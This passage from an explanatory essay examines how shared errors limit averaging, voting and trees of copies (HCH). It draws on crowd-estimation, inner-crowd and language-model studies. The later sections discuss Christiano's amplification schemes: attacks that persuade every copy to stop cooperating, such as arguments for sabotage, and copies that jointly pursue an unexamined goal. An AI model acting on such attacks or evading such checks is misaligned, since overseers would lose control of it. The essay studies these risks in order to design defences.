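| Task | Students | Correct answer | Mean guess | Error of the mean | Guesses less accurate than the mean |
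|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies | 105 | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% |
| Paper strip | 139 | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% |
| Book pages | 139 | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% |

Nobre and Fontanari drew 10,000 random subgroups of each size they studied, because one crowd per task is not enough to measure a correlation. If diversity made groups more accurate, the more diverse subgroups should have had clearly smaller errors. In subgroups of 10 to 60 students, the correlation between diversity and group error ranged from −0.005 to 0.07 for the candies and from −0.11 to 0.28 for the strip. They concluded there was no significant correlation. They give no coefficients for the book, but describe its results as similar to those for the candies.

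This is fairly weak evidence, because subgroups drawn from the same hundred or so students overlap heavily. They also share whatever bias the whole crowd has, so they cannot show what would happen if people with a different bias joined.

The same data are more informative about shared bias. By the identity, the spreads that Nobre and Fontanari report imply that the squared error of the mean was about 1 percent of the average squared error for the strip, 18 percent for the candies and 55 percent for the book. The students were good at judging lengths, and most of their errors canceled. Their errors on the book were largely shared, so adding another thousand students like them would hardly have improved the mean. Distinct people who share a misconception can evidently do almost as badly as copies.

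Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, avoided the overlap by using about 600 separate rounds of professional economists' forecasts of US gross domestic product, made between 1968 and 2019. More diversity went with a larger group error, with a correlation of 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four. The economists' average error also rose when their forecasts were more spread out, so this result is consistent with the identity. Forecasters may disagree more when the economy is harder to predict, so the correlation does not show that diversity does harm.

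Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but no bias, and the correlations rose to between 0.37 and 0.44. They rose because, without bias, the only expected error left in the formula for copies is σ²/n, which grows with the spread of the forecasts.

### Other ways to measure error

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if its expected squared error is no larger than that of a member chosen at random. This definition compares a crowd with its own members, so Nora's copies always count as wise, even when their mean is 20 visitors too low. The paper adds that other measures of accuracy can change its conclusions.

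Plain distance from the truth is one such measure. The copies who answer 78, 80 and 82 miss by 20 on average, and their mean also misses by 20, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. The same is true of the people who answer 70, 85 and 85. By this measure, averaging helps only if some estimates are too high and others too low. The group that answers 80, 105 and 130 misses by 18.3 on average, but its mean misses by only 5.

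Averaging can even do harm. Suppose the penalty for an error is the square root of its distance from the truth, so that a large miss is only a little worse than a moderate one. If the true value is 100 and three people answer 70, 85 and 85, their average penalty is 4.41, but the penalty for their mean answer is 4.47. When everyone is wrong in the same direction, picking one person at random does better on this measure, on average, than using the mean.

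Similarly, a larger group can do worse if only a close answer counts. In the candy experiment, the mean of five random guesses had a 14 percent chance of being within 5 percent of the truth, the best of any group size. A single guess was more likely to be that close than the mean of twenty or more. As groups grew, the errors of their means settled near the full crowd's 16.5 percent, so the means stopped landing close to the truth by luck. The same happens with large groups of copies. If Nora's attendance estimates were 20 too low on average and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, one copy would come within five visitors of the truth 12 percent of the time. The mean of ten copies would do so less than 1 percent of the time, even though its expected squared error is much lower.

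The identity also fails for votes. Wood and colleagues proved that when answers are either right or wrong, no measure of disagreement that ignores the correct answer can determine how much a group gains by combining its answers. On Nora's misleading yes-or-no questions, three copies sometimes disagree, but their majority is right less often than a single copy.

### When nobody knows the answer

Prediction diversity depends only on the estimates, so anyone can calculate it without knowing the truth. If the estimates are 78, 80 and 82, averaging them reduces squared error by 2.7, whatever the attendance turns out to be. If 80 people come, the estimates have an average squared error of 2.7 and their mean is exactly right. If 100 people come, the average squared error is 402.7 and the mean's is 400. Prediction diversity therefore gives the exact size of the improvement, but not how much error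 is left.

For the same reason, the theorem cannot show whether distinct people would do better than copies. In the fête example, one group of distinct people beat the copies and the other only equaled them, and telling those groups apart requires knowing which guesses were too high and which were too low. The theorem also applies only to averages of estimates of the same number, so it does not cover a node that combines one copy's report on flight prices with another's report on the climate.

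An observer can measure σ² as precisely as they like by sampling enough copies who vary independently, but can measure b only with questions whose answers someone already knows.

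## How much repeated judgments by one mind differ

Nobody can ask a thousand copies of Nora the same question and measure how much their answers vary, so the evidence comes from psychologists asking a living person the same question twice and researchers asking a language model the same question thirty times. These experiments give some idea of how much of one mind's error changes from one answer to the next, which is the only part of the error that extra copies can remove.

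### Why copies might disagree

Copies in the same state can differ only through chance events in the brain, such as which memory comes up first, or through how the tree treats them. The tree's designer could reword the question for some copies or list the options in another order. One copy could read the newcomer's references while another reads a letter from a former landlord. The designer could also assign roles, so that one copy argues for giving the newcomer a key and another argues against it. If an AI system stands in for Nora and is uncertain how she would answer, its answers may vary from one occasion to the next, even on questions she would always answer the same way.

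Giving copies different documents brings new information into the tree. The other methods can only bring out more of what Nora already knows, and some do not do that.

In another invented example, Nora has two ways of estimating attendance at the fête. She gets 80 people from last year's turnout and 110 from the number of houses in the village. She has no firm preference, so half of her copies use each method and their mean is 95. If 100 people come, the mean is closer than either estimate. The variation among her copies samples Nora's real uncertainty, because each answer rests on something she believes.

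If every copy relied on last year's turnout and the designer added a random number to each answer, the answers would differ only by noise, which wouldn't move their mean.

### Asking one person twice

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler ran the best-known experiment on repeated guesses in 2008. They asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Then they unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, after registering their analysis plan. The table gives the mean squared errors from both studies, as Steegen and colleagues report them.

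| Study and delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Share of error that varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, none | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 30% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 45% |
| Steegen and colleagues, none | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 20% |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 31% |

In all four groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, with a squared error 8 to 18 percent lower than the first guess's. Second guesses were worse than first ones, so people had not simply looked up the answers in between.

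The last column is a rough calculation from the others. If two guesses vary independently around a person's own average, averaging them removes half of the variance σ². In the first row, the mean squared error is 596.5 for the individual guesses and 508 for their average, a reduction of 88.5. Doubling this gives a variance of 177, or 30 percent of the mean squared error of a single guess. By this estimate, between 55 and 80 percent of the squared error would remain however many answers from the same person were averaged.

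Even that may be too hopeful, because the instructions required a different second guess. Someone who was happy with 30 percent had to write down another number, which may have added noise.

Other attempts to replicate the immediate version had weaker results. Steegen and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Kathleen Hourihan and Aaron Benjamin in which the squared error was 502 for the first guess and 484 for the average of the two guesses. In unpublished data from Banker and McCoy, the error fell only from 463 to 452, which could be due to chance.

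It is less clear whether waiting helps. In the original study, the three-week delay reliably increased the gain over the first guess but not over the second, while in the replication it reliably increased the gain over the second but not over the first. In both studies, the gain was over 40 percent larger after a delay when measured against the mean error of the two guesses. But the replication's delayed group was older and answered online, while the others answered in a supervised room, so the groups differed in more than the delay.

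### Assuming the first answer was wrong

A second guess can improve the average even if it is worse than the first. If Nora first guesses 80 and the truth is 100, any second guess between 80 and 160 brings the average closer to the truth. A second guess of 150 is off by 50, while her first was off by 20, but because the errors are in opposite directions, the average is 115, which is off by only 15.

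Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get people to make such guesses. They had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half then simply estimated again. The others had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate.

| Averaged with the first estimate | Reduction in error | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
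|---|---|---|
| Same person's plain second estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same person's estimate after assuming an error | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's first estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

These figures suggest that the instruction makes a second guess worth about half as much as a second person. White and Antonakis disputed this after reanalyzing the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*. Students repeated their first date 20 percent of the time without the instruction and less than 1 percent of the time with it. Herzog and Hertwig had scored each student by the median gain across the 40 questions, and a repeated date counts as a gain of zero, so 29 of the 51 students who simply estimated again had a median gain of zero. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups,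 from about 131 to about 126.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people's reluctance to change an answer is real, so there is no reason to exclude its effects from a measure of accuracy. They conceded that the advantage of their instruction depends on the measure. The instruction clearly makes people change their answers more often, but the evidence that it makes the average more accurate is weak.

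Asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low can reduce the benefit of averaging it with a second guess. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine studies with 8,465 people, most of whom estimated things like the percentage of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports. Some of them had to answer this question before guessing again, which made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than their first, in the same direction. The question increased the gain from averaging when the correct answer was extreme. On most questions it was not, and the gain shrank and sometimes disappeared or became a loss.

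Gaertig and Simmons describe two ways people might produce a second guess. They might draw it afresh from the range of answers that seem plausible to them, or start from their first guess and move up or down at random. In a simulated example, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess 64 percent of the time if the second guess was drawn afresh, but only 44 percent of the time if it was a random adjustment.

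The difference is much greater for a large crowd of copies. The average of their fresh guesses converges on Nora's average, while the average of random adjustments to a single guess converges on that guess. In the raffle-ticket example, averaging very many fresh guesses reduces the expected squared error from 404 to 4, but averaging random adjustments to one copy's guess leaves it at 404. A designer who wants errors to cancel should therefore not show copies an earlier answer and ask them to vary it.

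Taking on a role is another way to get one person to use different knowledge. In a study of the 2007 Swiss election, Herzog and Hertwig asked people for one forecast from their own perspective and one from that of somebody unlike them. Averaging the two forecasts produced gains similar to those they had reported for dates. But the forecaster has to imagine the other person. Nora could answer as a trusting neighbor and notice a reason she had overlooked. If she thinks trusting people are fools, though, she may give the neighbor only foolish reasons.

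### A second guess and a second person

The largest set of repeated guesses comes from a Dutch casino chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, Holland Casino invited visitors to guess, for a €100,000 prize, how many small objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analyzed the almost 1.2 million guesses from these competitions. About 60,000 players each year guessed more than once.

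In all three years, the average of a player's first two guesses was more accurate than either guess. In 2013 the squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for their average. But combining guesses from different players worked far better. Ten guesses from one player were about as accurate as guesses from 1.6 to 2 different players, and by extrapolation, infinitely many would be only as accurate as guesses from 1.6 to 2.1. Part of the benefit came from learning, since later guesses were better than earlier ones. Without learning, infinitely many guesses from one player would be about as accurate as guesses from 1.5 players.

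Van Dolder and van den Assem explain this result by dividing each error into three parts: a bias μ that the whole crowd shares, a personal bias that differs between people with variance τ², and momentary noise with variance σ². The expected squared errors are then:

infinitely many guesses by one person: μ² + τ²

one guess each from T people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

Averaging infinitely many guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging one guess each from T people when T = 1 + σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of momentary noise and τ² is the variance of personal bias. If T is about 1.5, personal bias has about twice the variance of momentary noise. Leaving aside the crowd's bias, averaging in a second guess from the same person then removes a sixth of the expected squared error, and averaging infinitely many removes a third, while averaging in one guess from a second person removes half.

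Averaging the judgments of different people can cancel their personal biases but not μ, the bias they share, while averaging copies of one person cancels neither. The shared bias can be large. In 2015, more than 400,000 guesses had a geometric mean that was 86 percent too high, and the geometric mean suits such widely scattered numbers better than the ordinary mean.

The casino data also suggest that averaging a player's guesses works better when they are made further apart. The correlation between a player's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 for guesses submitted together to about 0.5 for guesses several weeks apart, and the error reduction from averaging them rose from 16–18 percent to about 30 percent. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the temporary part of the similarity between two guesses halves about every eight days. Because the players chose when to guess, something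 other than time may explain part of this effect. Even with unlimited delays, averaging infinitely many guesses from one player would reduce error no more than averaging one guess each from two people.

If this holds for Nora, copies made on mornings several weeks apart would cancel more error than copies made on one morning. Copies also have the advantage that, unlike the players, they don't remember each other's answers. But only the closest guess won, which gave players a reason to spread out guesses they submitted together. The data may therefore exaggerate how much a person's judgment varies at one sitting.

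Everyone at the casino looked at the same container, and personal biases came only from eyesight, geometry and understanding of the task. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect people to differ in more ways on most real questions, which would make repeated guesses by one person even less valuable compared with guesses from different people. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment in which people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging one person's answers improved accuracy, and averaging across people improved it further.

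### Thirty answers from one language model

A language model can answer the same question thirty times without remembering its earlier answers, which a person can hardly do. Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose voting results appeared earlier, tested 13 models on five sets of questions with right or wrong answers. The models have publicly available weights and between 3 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ten of them also have usable results on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. An answer to a Fermi problem counts as accurate if it is within a factor of ten of the reference value.

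The table gives average accuracy. The combined answer is the most common of the thirty, or their geometric mean for estimates. In the last column, five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own twice.

| Questions | One answer | Thirty answers combined | At least one of thirty accurate | Five answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% | 61.9% |
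| The same with larger numbers | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% | 32.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% | 39.7% |
| Difficult general knowledge | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% | 55.2% |
| School science | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| Fermi problems | 31.6% | 33.4% | 57.3% | 32.6% |

Voting among thirty answers barely helped, because a vote converges on the answer the model gives most often. On many questions the right answer was among the thirty but was not the most common. A vote discards this variation, but a method of recognizing right answers, such as having a copy check a proof, could use it.

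Errors on the Fermi problems were measured in powers of ten, with a maximum of three. Averaging five answers reduced the typical error by about 6 percent. About 87 percent of the squared error was bias on individual questions, so averaging even infinitely many answers could remove only about 13 percent of it. When questions with implausible reference values were excluded, bias still made up 82 percent.

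A model's repeated answers to a question can share an error even if the model is nearly unbiased overall. Qwen3-8B's overestimates and underestimates almost balanced across all the questions, but its answers to the same question were so alike that averaging five of them reduced its error by only 2 percent. An overestimate on one question does not offset an underestimate on another when each question needs its own answer.

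In one example, five copies of a model estimated how long a line all the people in Australia would form if they joined hands. All five sensibly multiplied the population by an arm span, but four reported an answer about ten times smaller than the product they had calculated. After the copies saw each other's answers, the fifth, which had been closest to the truth, divided its answer by ten to match the majority.

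In grade-school mathematics, by contrast, revision nearly doubled accuracy. Checkable steps probably helped, since a model can recognize a correct calculation in another answer. The gain was almost the same with one other copy (26.5 points) as with twenty-nine (26.6). The models had to give their first answer before explaining it, so revision was also their first chance to reason before answering. No model revised its answer alone, so how much the other copies contributed is unknown. A single model allowed to write five times as much improved by 12.4 points. Going from five copies to thirty made six of the 13 models less accurate after revision and three more accurate.

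Different instructions did little to reduce bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested them mainly on a mixed team of five models on the Fermi problems. Giving each model a different template for the whole estimate raised accuracy from 33.1 to 36.3 percent, a gain within the margin of error. Suggesting different ways to break down the problem didn't help the mixed team or copies of one model. Raising the randomness setting increased the spread of four models' estimates by 30 to 70 percent but left their accuracy almost unchanged, as adding random numbers to Nora's answers would.

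Mixing different models helped more. On the Fermi problems, combining one answer each from five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, gave an error 26 percent lower than the average member's. The combined answer was also more accurate than the best member's. On questions with right or wrong answers, a majority vote of the same five models scored 39.8 percent, which was 7.8 points above their average but 2.5 points below the strongest of them, since a vote counts a weak model as much as a strong one. The best team of five that Fortuna and Bertalanič could put together also scored below its strongest member, at 83.2 percent compared with 86.8 percent.

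The models also shared some biases. All ten erred in the same direction on 31.5 percent of the Fermi problems, or 19.1 percent when questions with implausible reference values were excluded.

Repeated answers from one model differ only because its words are chosen partly by chance, so they are a good test of what voting and averaging do to copies. But they are a poor guide to how much a person's copies would vary, because a model doesn't get tired and the experimenter sets its randomness. The two models that reasoned before answering varied more than the others and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from combining thirty answers, while the rest gained at most one point. A person who thinks before answering might resemble those two more than the others. By the rough calculation above, 20 to 45 percent of squared error varied between guesses in the human experiments, compared with 13 percent for the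 models on Fermi problems. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions were different and the people had to change their answers.

### Clones drawn from a predictor's uncertainty

An AI system that imitates Nora has to guess at anything it has not learned about her. In one proposal for approximating HCH, each time a node asks a question, the system answers as a clone, a person drawn at random from all the people Nora might be, given what the system knows. The tree is therefore made up of slightly different people instead of identical ones. For example, if the system doesn't know Nora's favorite color, two clones may name different colors, whereas the real Nora would name the same one twice.

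When the system is unsure whether Nora makes an error, this means that only some of the clones make it, but they may still be the majority. Suppose the real Nora distrusts strangers and the system gives this a probability of 30 percent. About 30 percent of the clones then refuse the honest newcomer a key, and the majority correctly votes to give the newcomer one. If the system gives it a probability of 70 percent, the majority refuses, as exact copies of Nora would. If the system gives it 70 percent but Nora actually trusts strangers, the majority has a prejudice that she doesn't. A vote among many clones therefore follows the system's best guess about Nora, whether or not that guess is right.

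Estimates are similar. If the system predicts that Nora will estimate 80 visitors, with a plausible range of 65 to 95, the clones will disagree more than her copies would, but their mean will still be about 80.

Every clone makes the errors that the system is certain Nora makes. If the system has ten years of her letters complaining about strangers, none of the clones will trust the newcomer. The clones also share any false belief that every plausible version of Nora would hold, such as a rumor the whole village accepts, and anything the system is confident about but has wrong. As the system learns more about Nora, the clones become more alike, until they differ only as much as actual copies of her would. They therefore differ least in her best-known habits, which are likely to include any strong prejudice.

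Clones can also make mistakes that Nora's copies would not. Suppose she always enters a payment in either the cash book or the bank book, never both, and the system assigns each book equal probability. One node asks a clone what the cash book contains, asks another clone about the bank book, and adds their answers. Copies of the real Nora would count the payment once. Two clones may have different habits, so they miss the payment a quarter of the time and count it twice another quarter of the time. Taking the majority answer from several clones on each subquestion solves this only if the system assigns one book a clearly higher probability.

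A system could avoid such mismatches by predicting Nora's answers jointly, but this is much harder to learn than predicting each answer separately. Christiano was pessimistic about predicting HCH this way, but optimistic that a tree of clones would be useful anyway.

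## How shared errors travel through a tree of questions

In HCH, each copy chooses which subquestions to ask, answers the ones she receives, judges the answers that come back and combines them. A large vote among copies would produce the template's most common answer, but the tree's answer can be better or worse than that because the template's dispositions affect the result at many points.

### Four steps at which one disposition can enter

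Suppose the village club asks a tree of copies of Nora whether the newcomer, who is honest, can safely hold the key to the cash box. The copy at the top starts by choosing subquestions. She asks what a thief could do with the key and what villagers say about the newcomer. She doesn't ask whether the newcomer has looked after money before, although that answer is the most likely to change her mind.

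The copy who collects village opinion hears that the newcomer is quiet and reports that the newcomer is secretive. When another copy reports that the newcomer handed in a lost wallet, the top copy suspects a trick to win people's trust, though she would have believed the same story about an old friend. When she combines the reports, she gives one vague worry more weight than two good deeds.

Each step may be only slightly unfair. Suppose a fair reading of everything the tree could have found makes the newcomer eight times as likely to be honest as dishonest. If Nora's distrust halves these odds at each of the four steps, the tree's final answer makes the newcomer twice as likely to be dishonest as honest.

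A copy who answers alone also decides what to consider and how much weight to give it, so a tree is not necessarily more prejudiced than she is. But a tree repeats the four steps at every level, and a copy higher up receives reports that Nora's distrust has already influenced.

### How a wrong answer moves upward

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* warned that a human's consistent mistakes in combining answers become part of the standard. Experiments in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) give some idea of how often errors carry through. A language model split up problems such as stringing letters together, solved the pieces and merged the results, and its mistakes on the pieces often ended up in the merged answer. The model sometimes recovered. In one important kind of recovery, it failed to write out its subproblems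 in the required format, so it treated the whole problem as a single piece and solved it that way, which had little to do with checking.

Errors also tend to follow other errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made a mistake in 3.1 percent of reasoning steps that followed a correct step, and in 8.9 percent of those that followed a mistake. Some of this difference probably arises because mistakes were more common late in a chain of reasoning, where two neighboring steps are more likely to both be wrong even if neither affects the other.

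Dividing a task more finely does not always help. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes language-model agents that worked out value-added tax under five divisions of labor. When agents had the widest tasks, 49 runs gave a wrong result, and in 30 of these the first mistake was about which jurisdiction applied. With the narrowest tasks, 46 runs gave a wrong result, and in 39 the first mistake came at the last step, where an agent reconciled the others' findings. Two intermediate divisions did best, with 34 wrong results each.

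In HCH, Nora always has to combine the answers to the subquestions, however finely she divides the question about the key.

### Rare failures and repeated votes

Christiano distinguished two problems that a tree has to solve. Reliability amplification means reducing the rare, random failures that a copy can make on any question. Security amplification means making it harder to find questions on which every copy fails.

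His example of a rare failure is that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm. A large tree makes such failures common. If a node combines ten answers, each with a 1 percent chance of being bad, and one bad answer spoils the result, the result is bad almost 10 percent of the time. One level up, where the result depends on a hundred answers, it is bad 63 percent of the time.

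Christiano's remedy is to give the question to three deliberators, who talk for a while, each propose an answer, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. If each fails independently with probability e, the probability that at least two fail is:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

For small e, this is on the order of e squared. If only one fails, the other two can outvote it, provided they recognize each other's proposals as sound. If they can't, and the group picks a proposal at random, the failure rate is still e.

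Deliberators with good answers may well have trouble recognizing each other, since most questions have more than one good answer. Christiano imagines deliberators choosing at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If those with good answers have no way to agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate can't fall below 1 percent. He therefore treated e squared as the best case and thought a reduction by some constant factor was more likely. He also assumed that the deliberators are about equally able, since a much cleverer one could persuade the others, and copies of one person easily meet this condition.

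In the best case, voting can remove more failures than combining adds. If three copies vote on each of the ten subquestions, a failure rate of 1 percent falls to 0.03 percent before the node combines the answers, and the combined answer is bad 0.3 percent of the time. After another level, it is bad less than 0.03 percent of the time. But if the failure rate starts above about 3.5 percent, combining adds more failures at each level than voting removes.

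All of this depends on failures being rare on every question. The next table shows what happens when groups of three vote and their results go into further votes of three. The votes are independent once the question is fixed.

| Rounds of voting | Copies used | Error rate, starting at 5% | Error rate, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 80% |
| One | 3 | 0.7% | 90% |
| Two | 9 | 0.02% | 97% |
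| Three | 27 | Less than 0.00001% | 99.7% |

In the earlier example, Nora's error rate on misleading questions is 80 percent. A tree that votes at each level therefore almost eliminates her mistakes in adding numbers, but makes her misjudgments of newcomers almost certain.

### When the counters make mistakes too

In a tree of copies, Nora also has to count the votes, and she may miscount. John von Neumann studied the same problem in 1952 for electronic components. A majority gate is a component that receives several yes-or-no signals and outputs the most common one. If its three inputs are each wrong independently with probability a, and the gate itself reverses its output with probability ε, then its output is wrong with probability:

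(1 − ε)(3a² − 2a³) + ε(1 − 3a² + 2a³)

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) explains why one sixth is the critical value of ε. If ε is below one sixth, the output can be more reliable than the inputs. At one sixth or above, inputs that are right more often than not always produce a less reliable output. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that this limit holds for any tree of three-input gates, whether or not the gates take majorities. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit rises to about 23 percent.

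Even below the limit, repeated votes cannot remove all the errors. By von Neumann's formula, an error rate that starts below one half settles at 5.9 percent if Nora miscounts 5 percent of the time, and at 31 percent if she miscounts 15 percent of the time. On misleading questions, where the error rate starts above one half, it settles at 94.1 percent and 69 percent respectively, because her miscounts occasionally produce the right answer.

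The proof assumes that each gate fails independently and is equally likely to fail in either direction. This describes a copy who loses count, but not one who thinks that anyone who voted for the newcomer must have been fooled, and so ignores the vote. Every copy who counts would ignore it for the same reason.

This treatment does work on random failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors at each one. To have even a 50 percent chance of completing a million steps without an error, a system has to fail on fewer than one step in 1.4 million. The paper's system also discards any output whose form suggests a higher risk of error, especially correlated error. This helps with shared errors only if they affect the form of the answer, and Nora's refusals are as neat and well written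 as her correct totals.

### Questions on which every copy fails

Christiano calls a message an attack if it makes a copy stop cooperating, as a clever argument for sabotage might. An argument that persuades one copy will persuade every copy that reads it, so ten copies resist it no better than one. Christiano proposed dividing the message among the copies so that none has to deal with all of it.

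To say what dividing achieves, he needed a measure of how complex a question is. Suppose that someone asks him to make up questions at random, by any method that isn't malicious. If he would come up with question Q with probability µ(Q), then its complexity is:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

A question that he would produce once in a thousand attempts has a complexity of about ten, using base-2 logarithms. Half the time, he produces a question by thinking of another question and taking one of its subquestions.

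Subquestions tend to be simpler than the questions they come from because many different questions can lead to the same subquestion. Someone might ask "When did this happen?" while investigating whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent question as long as the parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that could have led to the subquestion. With sixteen subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question.

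Let k₀ be the complexity below which the group can no longer divide a question, and k_A the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy. If k₀ is lower than k_A, the group can divide any attack into pieces too simple to be attacks themselves, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. A group of such groups would be even harder to attack, and with enough repetition an attack might become too complex for anyone to find.

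The argument assumes, among other things, that every question above k₀ divides into strictly simpler ones and that every question below it is safe. Christiano thought testers could look for unsafe questions below k₀, since ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. On his scale, these numbers correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100.

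Copies that each behave well may still behave badly as a group. In Christiano's example, one copy works out what the user wants, another works out which action would best achieve it, and together they pursue a goal that neither has examined. He was sure his measure of complexity was not the right one and hoped someone would find a better one. He later added that the procedure he had in mind, in which no copy reads the whole input, cannot work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

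Dividing everything also loses some of the person's abilities. A person who translates a sentence by ear may be unable to explain how, so copies who each see a single word will translate it badly. Christiano accepted this loss and hoped the tree could make up for it by other means, such as looking words up in a dictionary.

This argument works much better for rare and elaborate attacks than for Nora's distrust. She would think of the question "Can I trust this stranger?" herself, probably within a few dozen attempts, so its complexity is very low. If that complexity is below k₀, the tree can't divide the question, and the assumption that simple questions are safe is false.

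### What the parts conceal

Dividing a question can still help with a prejudice that only the whole question triggers. One copy of Nora could check whether another club's accounts balanced over five years, without knowing that the newcomer was its treasurer. Another could compare the dates in two letters of reference with the names covered up. Neither copy would have reason for suspicion, and they would report that the accounts balance and the dates match. A vote on whether the newcomer should have the key can't use Nora's fairness about accounts and dates in this way.

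However, the copy who chooses these parts has seen the whole question. She has to think of asking about the accounts and see a reason to leave out the newcomer's name. People usually hide a name from a judge because they suspect it would influence the judgment, but Nora doesn't think her view of newcomers is a prejudice. The copy who combines the reports also knows who they are about, and may discount good accounts on the grounds that a careful thief would keep them too.

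Dividing a question can also hide a flaw from people who would otherwise notice it. Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes. Another expert added quotes as rebuttals. At least four other people then judged whether each step was convincing, without seeing the review or the other steps. An argument passed only if all its steps did.

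Under the rule that Ought used to study mistakes, nine of the 25 arguments for false claims passed. In eight of the nine, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The evidence of their age was scattered throughout the review, so no short quote could correct the impression.

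These judges were different people and disagreed a great deal, but their average judgment of most steps was above 50 percent, including steps supporting false claims. This suggests that they shared a tendency to believe what they read. Ought could let fewer false claims pass by giving more weight to the most skeptical judges. With the best settings, only one false claim passed, along with 10 of the 24 true ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and accuracy varied greatly with the settings. Giving extra weight to skeptics also requires knowing that the group is too trusting, and in Nora's case it would make matters worse.

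### Finding an argument and recognizing it

In a tree, one copy with a good idea may also be enough. Suppose only 1 percent of Nora's copies think of a particular sound argument for trusting the newcomer, but all of them would accept it if they read it. The 1 percent would lose a vote, but in a tree that passes arguments along, 300 copies have a 95 percent chance of finding the argument, and the copy at the top then accepts it. Mathematics often works like this, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. This ability to spread a rare good argument is the best reason to expect a tree of copies to correct errors that every copy would make alone.

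There is some evidence that people can recognize flaws in their own reasoning when it is presented as somebody else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the explanation was really their own, and the researchers told them they had originally given a different answer.

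Slightly more than half of the participants said afterward that they had noticed the switch. Of those who hadn't, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 percent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 percent of those for right ones. The share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 percent. In a second experiment, the rejection rate was 58 percent.

These people were critical because the researchers had led them to think that they disagreed with the conclusion, but copies of Nora would often agree with each other. Trouche and colleagues explain that people examine an argument closely if they disagree with its conclusion and only superficially if they agree. When one copy of Nora explains to another why the newcomer can't have a key, the second already agrees. She examines closely only the rare argument in the newcomer's favor. She may judge that argument fairly and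 accept it, but she also accepts weak arguments against the newcomer with little examination.

Even the critical participants were not very good at telling right from wrong. They accepted 59 percent of their arguments for right answers and 34 percent of those for wrong ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by only about 1.7. If 1 argument in 100 is sound, nine judges who err independently would all have to accept an argument before it was more likely to be sound than not. Nine copies of Nora who read the same argument do not err independently, since whatever appeals to one tends to appeal to the others.

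Logic problems also leave little room for prejudice. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports experiments in which people rated arguments that were good, inconsistent or based on an appeal to authority. They rated the good arguments highest, so they could recognize quality, but they also preferred arguments that agreed with their beliefs. Belief had a larger maximum effect than quality, and PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports that its effect was about three times as large.

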